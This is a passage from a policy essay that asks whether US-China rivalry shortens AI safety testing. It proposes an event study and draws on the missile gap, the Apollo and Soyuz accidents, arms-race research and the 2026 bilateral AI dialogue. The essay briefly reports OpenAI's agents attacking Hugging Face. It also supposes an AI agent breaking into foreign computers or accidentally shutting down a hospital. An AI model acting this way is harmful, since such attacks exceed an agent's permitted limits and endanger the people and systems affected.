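Separating American and Chinese hardware could make future agreements harder to verify. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Miller, who thinks the controls are working, mentions the opposing argument that renting chips to Chinese companies could give the United States leverage over them. American officials could also learn from rentals roughly how much computing power a Chinese developer uses in Malaysia, because the November rule expects suppliers to keep records of who owns a data center's customers.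 If that developer moves its work to Huawei chips inside China, officials will have to guess how much it uses. An agreement to limit the training of dangerous models would then need inspectors in Chinese data centers, which Beijing would be much less likely to accept.

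## What evidence would separate a race effect from ordinary security competition

When the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in November 2026, officials may have wanted to win the AI race, weaken a military rival or look tough on China. To tell such motives apart, researchers need situations where the motives would lead to different actions.

### Four explanations and what they predict

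Four explanations fit most of the behavior that people blame on rivalry with China: a race effect, ordinary security competition, commercial competition and opportunism. Opportunists have chosen a policy for some other reason and cite the race to win support for it.

More than one explanation can be true at once. A company might shorten its testing by ten days, six because of Google and four because of DeepSeek. The table shows the behavior to expect if each cause acted alone.

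| Explanation | A foreign model closes the gap | A domestic rival releases a strong model | The foreign state behaves worse, without AI progress | Tension eases, but the gap stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race effect | Shorter tests, looser rules, and limits even on foreign developers accused of nothing | A weaker reaction than to an equally strong foreign model | Little change | Little change, unless the rival also seems less eager to win |
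| Ordinary security competition | New limits if the model has military uses | Little change | New limits on foreign developers | Fewer limits |
| Commercial competition | Shorter tests if the model takes customers away | The same reaction as to an equally popular foreign model | Little change | Little change |
| Opportunism | More talk of the race, but the same demands as before | The same demands, still with China as the reason | More talk of China, but the same demands | The same demands, with a new reason |

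A strong Chinese AI release, the event that attracts the most attention, is a poor test because every explanation predicts some reaction to it. A Chinese provocation that involves no AI progress is more informative. One candidate is the Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023, which angered Americans but gave them no information about Chinese AI. New limits on Chinese AI developers in the following weeks would have been evidence of ordinary security competition.

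Opportunism is the easiest to check with public records. Researchers could compare what lobbyists asked for in July 2026, just after Kimi K3's release, with what they asked for in September, when it had slipped down the rankings. If they made the same demands with the same warnings, K3's strength was probably not the reason for those demands, although some may have been worried about the next Chinese model.

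### A proposed event study

Economists measure how news affects share prices with event studies, which compare prices shortly before and after an announcement. Researchers could study safety testing in a similar way, though nobody appears to have carried out the design proposed below.

The researchers would first choose the events by a fixed rule, such as every model that scored within five points of the leader on an index with private tests. Without a rule, they might pick DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 because they remember the headlines. They would then look at the models American developers released in the eight weeks before and after each event, excluding those from the developer responsible for the event.

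For each model they would record how many days the company spent testing the final version, which safeguards it had at release, and whether it came out earlier than planned. The calculation for testing time would be:

extra effect of a Chinese release = (change after Chinese releases) − (change after American releases)

Suppose average testing time falls from 30 to 22 days after strong Chinese releases, and from 30 to 25 days after equally strong American ones. Any strong release then shortens testing by five days, and a Chinese release shortens it by three more, so the extra effect is −8 − (−5) = −3 days.

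The three-day cut in testing might still come from ordinary security competition, since managers may worry about what China's armed forces would do with the model. To check, the researchers would need to examine the weeks around events like the balloon incident. If tests also became three days shorter in those weeks, general fear of China would be the better explanation; otherwise, a race effect would be more likely.

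The number of releases is a serious limitation. Suppose the change in testing time varies from one event to another with a standard deviation of 10 days, and that the researchers find eight Chinese and eight American events. The standard error of the difference is

√(10²/8 + 10²/8) = 5 days

The study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were about 2.8 times the standard error, or 14 days. Detecting a one-week effect with the same probability would take 32 events of each kind. Chinese developers have released far fewer than 32 models that came so close to the leader, so the study could detect only a very large effect.

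Much of the necessary information is also private.

| Data | Availability | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Public | Companies often release a model in stages |
| Test scores | Mostly public | Companies can prepare for public tests |
| Safeguards at release | Partly public, in companies' safety reports | Descriptions are often too vague to compare |
| Dates of safety tests | Mostly private | Testing may start on unfinished versions |
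| Planned release dates | Private | Without them, nobody can tell whether a release was early |
| Internal messages about competitors | Private, unless a court or legislature obtains them | Managers may write with lawyers in mind |

The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could record each planned release date and testing schedule when the company sets it, and publish the records a year later. Researchers would learn more from one document showing that managers cancelled a test because of a Chinese model than from a dozen release dates.

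### What could bias the result

Other events can easily distort the comparison. K3 came out in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its training, so someone running a careless event study would conclude that a strong Chinese model had made OpenAI more cautious. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public two weeks before K3, so the periods around the two releases overlap almost completely.

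Companies also hear about competitors' models before release and may react early, which would make the change after release look too small. The American release may instead influence the Chinese one, if a Chinese company times its release to follow an American company's. Testing time also falls steadily as testers become more efficient, and comparing Chinese and American releases removes this trend only if both are spread fairly evenly over the years.

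Another problem is that the strongest Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are not, so a difference in reactions to them might have nothing to do with nationality. A free model can take a company's customers by undercutting its prices, which an expensive model can't do. American open-weight models would be a fairer comparison, but few come close to the leading model.

The design also can't detect constant pressure. If fear of China had shortened every American safety test by a week since 2023, tests would be equally short before and after each Chinese release, and the study would find no effect. Historical cases can help, because researchers can examine whole programs using declassified government records.

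### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence soon predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. But by September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, intelligence analysts put the Soviet total at only 10 to 25 launchers. The true number was probably lower, and the United States was ahead.

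Political scientist Jack Snyder offers an explanation for such errors in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He argues that small groups with a lot to gain from an aggressive policy organize better than the many taxpayers who each pay a little for it. These groups support one another's demands and exaggerate threats to justify the combined program. Politicians may come to believe the exaggerations, or find they can't abandon them after persuading the public.

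His account fits part of the missile gap well. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had about 120 launchers, while Army and Navy intelligence thought it had no more than a few. The Air Force, which would get most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimate. The low estimates were right, but they also suited the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, so their accuracy doesn't show that the two services were impartial.

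Interest groups can't explain the whole mistake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles and kept their number secret, so Americans were partly responding to what their rival did. Early analysts also had very little evidence. Snyder's theory best fits the Kennedy administration's later decision to settle on 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though it knew the United States was ahead.

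The missile gap shows that a democracy can spend heavily to catch up with a rival that is behind, but it doesn't show that warnings about Chinese AI are false. Americans can download and test many Chinese models, which they couldn't do with Soviet missiles. They can't test secret systems this way, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. They also report that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. If archives one day show that Beijing had no comparable program at the time, the missile gap will look like a close precedent.

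The United States bought more weapons than it needed, but it may have tested them just as carefully, so the case is a weak guide to risk-taking.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The race to the Moon is a closer comparison, because both governments were rushing to develop a dangerous new technology. On January 27, 1967, three American astronauts died when fire broke out in their Apollo 1 capsule during a test on the launch pad. Three months later, Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his Soyuz 1 capsule's parachutes failed and it crashed.

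NASA's review board never established exactly what started the Apollo fire, but thought an electrical fault was most likely. It blamed the high-pressure oxygen in the cabin, flammable materials, vulnerable wiring and a hatch the crew couldn't open quickly. NASA had not classified the test as hazardous. The board concluded that people absorbed in the difficulties of space travel had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety," and it did not list competition with Moscow as a cause.

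Some of those involved blamed the schedule. Flight director Gene Kranz recalls in his memoir telling his staff, "We were too gung ho about the schedule." That schedule came from Kennedy's 1961 promise to put a man on the Moon before 1970, which he made largely to beat the Soviet Union. State rivalry therefore plausibly contributed to the Apollo 1 fire. Habit is a competing explanation, because NASA had used pure oxygen on the launch pad in the Mercury and Gemini programs without a fatal fire and may have stopped worrying about it.

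The evidence of haste is stronger for Soyuz 1. In *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), historian Asif Siddiqi describes a troubled series of uncrewed tests before Komarov's flight. The Soviet Union had not sent anyone into space for two years, while the United States had flown ten Gemini crews, and the Soviet leadership wanted a success. But historians distrust a popular story that engineers had listed 203 faults and that Komarov expected to die. He died because the main parachute stuck in its container. That defect could have killed him on a slower schedule too, although another test flight might have revealed it.

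The presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* found that NASA had been under pressure to launch more often, even though it wasn't racing anyone to a destination. An organization can therefore rush without a foreign rival, so showing that Apollo's managers were in a hurry doesn't prove that rivalry with the Soviet Union caused the Apollo 1 fire.

After the accidents, the Soviet Union waited about 18 months before launching another crew, and the United States waited almost 21. Like OpenAI's pauses in 2026, these delays show that people in a race can still stop after a visible disaster. NASA became bolder again in late 1968, when it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first Saturn V rocket to carry a crew. NASA needed a different mission because the lunar lander was late, but the CIA had also warned that Soviet cosmonauts might fly around the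 Moon first.

The space race can support the claim that state rivalry creates tight deadlines even without commercial competition, since Soviet engineers had no shareholders or customers, but it is unclear how much danger those deadlines added. Two fatal accidents are a biased sample, because hurried flights that end safely attract fewer investigations. The people at greatest risk were the countries' own crews, whereas a failure of advanced AI could harm the whole world.

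### Do arms races cause conflict or reflect it?

Political scientists have faced a similar problem of cause and effect with arms races. In the spiral model, which Robert Jervis set out in 1976, a security dilemma drives two states to keep arming, and their growing fear makes war more likely. In the deterrence model, war comes from a state with aggressive aims, and its opponents may invite an attack if they fail to arm. Both models predict that states will arm before a war.

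Michael Wallace published an influential test in 1979. He examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 and found these results:

| Before the dispute | Disputes | Wars | Share that led to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| No arms race | 71 | 3 | 4% |

Critics replied that Wallace had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. Paul Diehl changed the method in 1983 and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a military build-up on both sides led to war. Ten of the 13 wars in his sample had no such build-up before them.

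Even Wallace's original figures wouldn't prove that arms races cause wars, because states that expect to fight will buy weapons first. Later researchers tried to address this by comparing countries that were already rivals. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found in 2011 that arms races raised the risk of war mainly in the later stages of long rivalries. An arms race may therefore make an existing rivalry more dangerous without having caused it.

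Charles Glaser asks instead whether arming was a reasonable choice for a state that wanted security. He thinks it can be when attack is easier than defense, when a declining state faces a rising rival, or when new technology makes a state's existing weapons obsolete. In other cases, an arms race wastes money and damages relations. Under his approach, some American AI measures against China would count as ordinary security competition even if they looked like racing. The race effect would be whatever went beyond what a state needed for its security.

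### Is AI an arms race at all?

Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, argues that the term "arms race" doesn't fit AI. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he points out that scholars usually speak of an arms race when two rivals increase their military spending or forces unusually fast. Estimates at the time put military AI at less than 1 percent of the US defense budget. Spending has grown since, but private companies still pay for most of the development.

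Scharre also compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology. Britain got no benefit from the battleships Germany launched before the First World War, but an American startup can use an improved version of Alibaba's Qwen the day it comes out. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power from general-purpose technologies mostly by spreading them through the whole economy, which takes decades. A country can invent the best version and still fall behind another that trains more engineers to use it.

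But the label matters less for safety than it might seem. Scharre himself fears that armed forces will deploy AI systems with too little testing because they think their rivals are doing so. A race effect needs only that belief about rivals, even if military budgets stay flat, and one area of AI where coming first seems decisive, such as finding flaws in an enemy's computer networks. Researchers should therefore study military and cyber systems individually, since an average across all of AI could hide a dangerous race in one field.

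### The US-China AI dialogue

If rivalry makes developers and officials take risks because they fear what the other side will do, reassurance should make them more careful. The American and Chinese governments have begun something like a test of this. They agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 to hold official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements.

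The September announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents left out most of what the channel would need to work. It gave no starting date and did not define an incident or specify what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for warnings. He thinks a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

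On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

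Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In its account, China said only that AI should stay under human control and did not mention military limits, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had already made a narrower agreement with President Biden in 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons.

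On November 20, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. It is unclear from the public record whether experts from the two governments held the separate session promised for November. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

Each possible outcome would favor a different explanation.

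| Outcome | Explanation it would favor |
|---|---|
| Both governments show that they are holding back risky AI work, and American safety tests become longer | Race effect |
| Military tension falls, and Washington lifts limits on Chinese developers while the AI gap stays the same | Ordinary security competition |
| The governments trust each other more, but testing times don't change | Commercial competition |
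| American officials stop citing China but still oppose the same safety rules | Opportunism |

Trump's promise of guardrails is the most interesting sign so far, because he had argued that regulation would help China win. If he now accepts limits because Xi will accept them too, fear of falling behind probably kept him from accepting them earlier. But he may also have been responding to technology outages in the United States, which KJZZ reports had put him under pressure and led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Concern about outages might have made him want guardrails even if China had no AI industry. Neither government has published any rules, so his words are weak evidence for either explanation.

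Washington tightened its chip rules days before the summit, but the American and Chinese militaries held talks on crisis communication in early November and on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea later that month. On December 1, senior Pentagon official Elbridge Colby said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China," according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If military tension alone explained the chip limits, they should have loosened as these contacts increased. Their tightening fits a race effect somewhat better, although divisions within the American government could also explain it, and a few meetings between officers may not have reduced American fears much.

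Political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a gesture is reassuring only if a state with hostile aims would have too much to lose by making it. By this standard, most of the steps since September are weak. A government determined to win the AI race could still hold a meeting or praise human control. Letting foreign inspectors see how a government tests its best models would be much more convincing, but neither government has offered this.

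A failure of the dialogue would also be hard to interpret. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single body with the technical skill, security authority and access to leaders that the talks require. The talks could stall for that reason even if both governments wanted them to succeed. Chris McGuire gives an explanation closer to a race effect. He says China is near enough to the American level to believe it can catch up. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts, without bargaining over concessions. Such contact could be useful, but it would show little about what either government was prepared to give up.

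The first serious incident would be a better test. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally shut down an American hospital, and Chinese officials warned the US government within an hour, even though that meant admitting the mistake and revealing what the agent could do. American officials would then have some reason to believe that China valued safety above a small advantage. If they responded by disclosing a similar failure of their own, and companies in both countries delayed similar agents until engineers had fixed the fault, the cooperation would be hard to dismiss as diplomacy for show.
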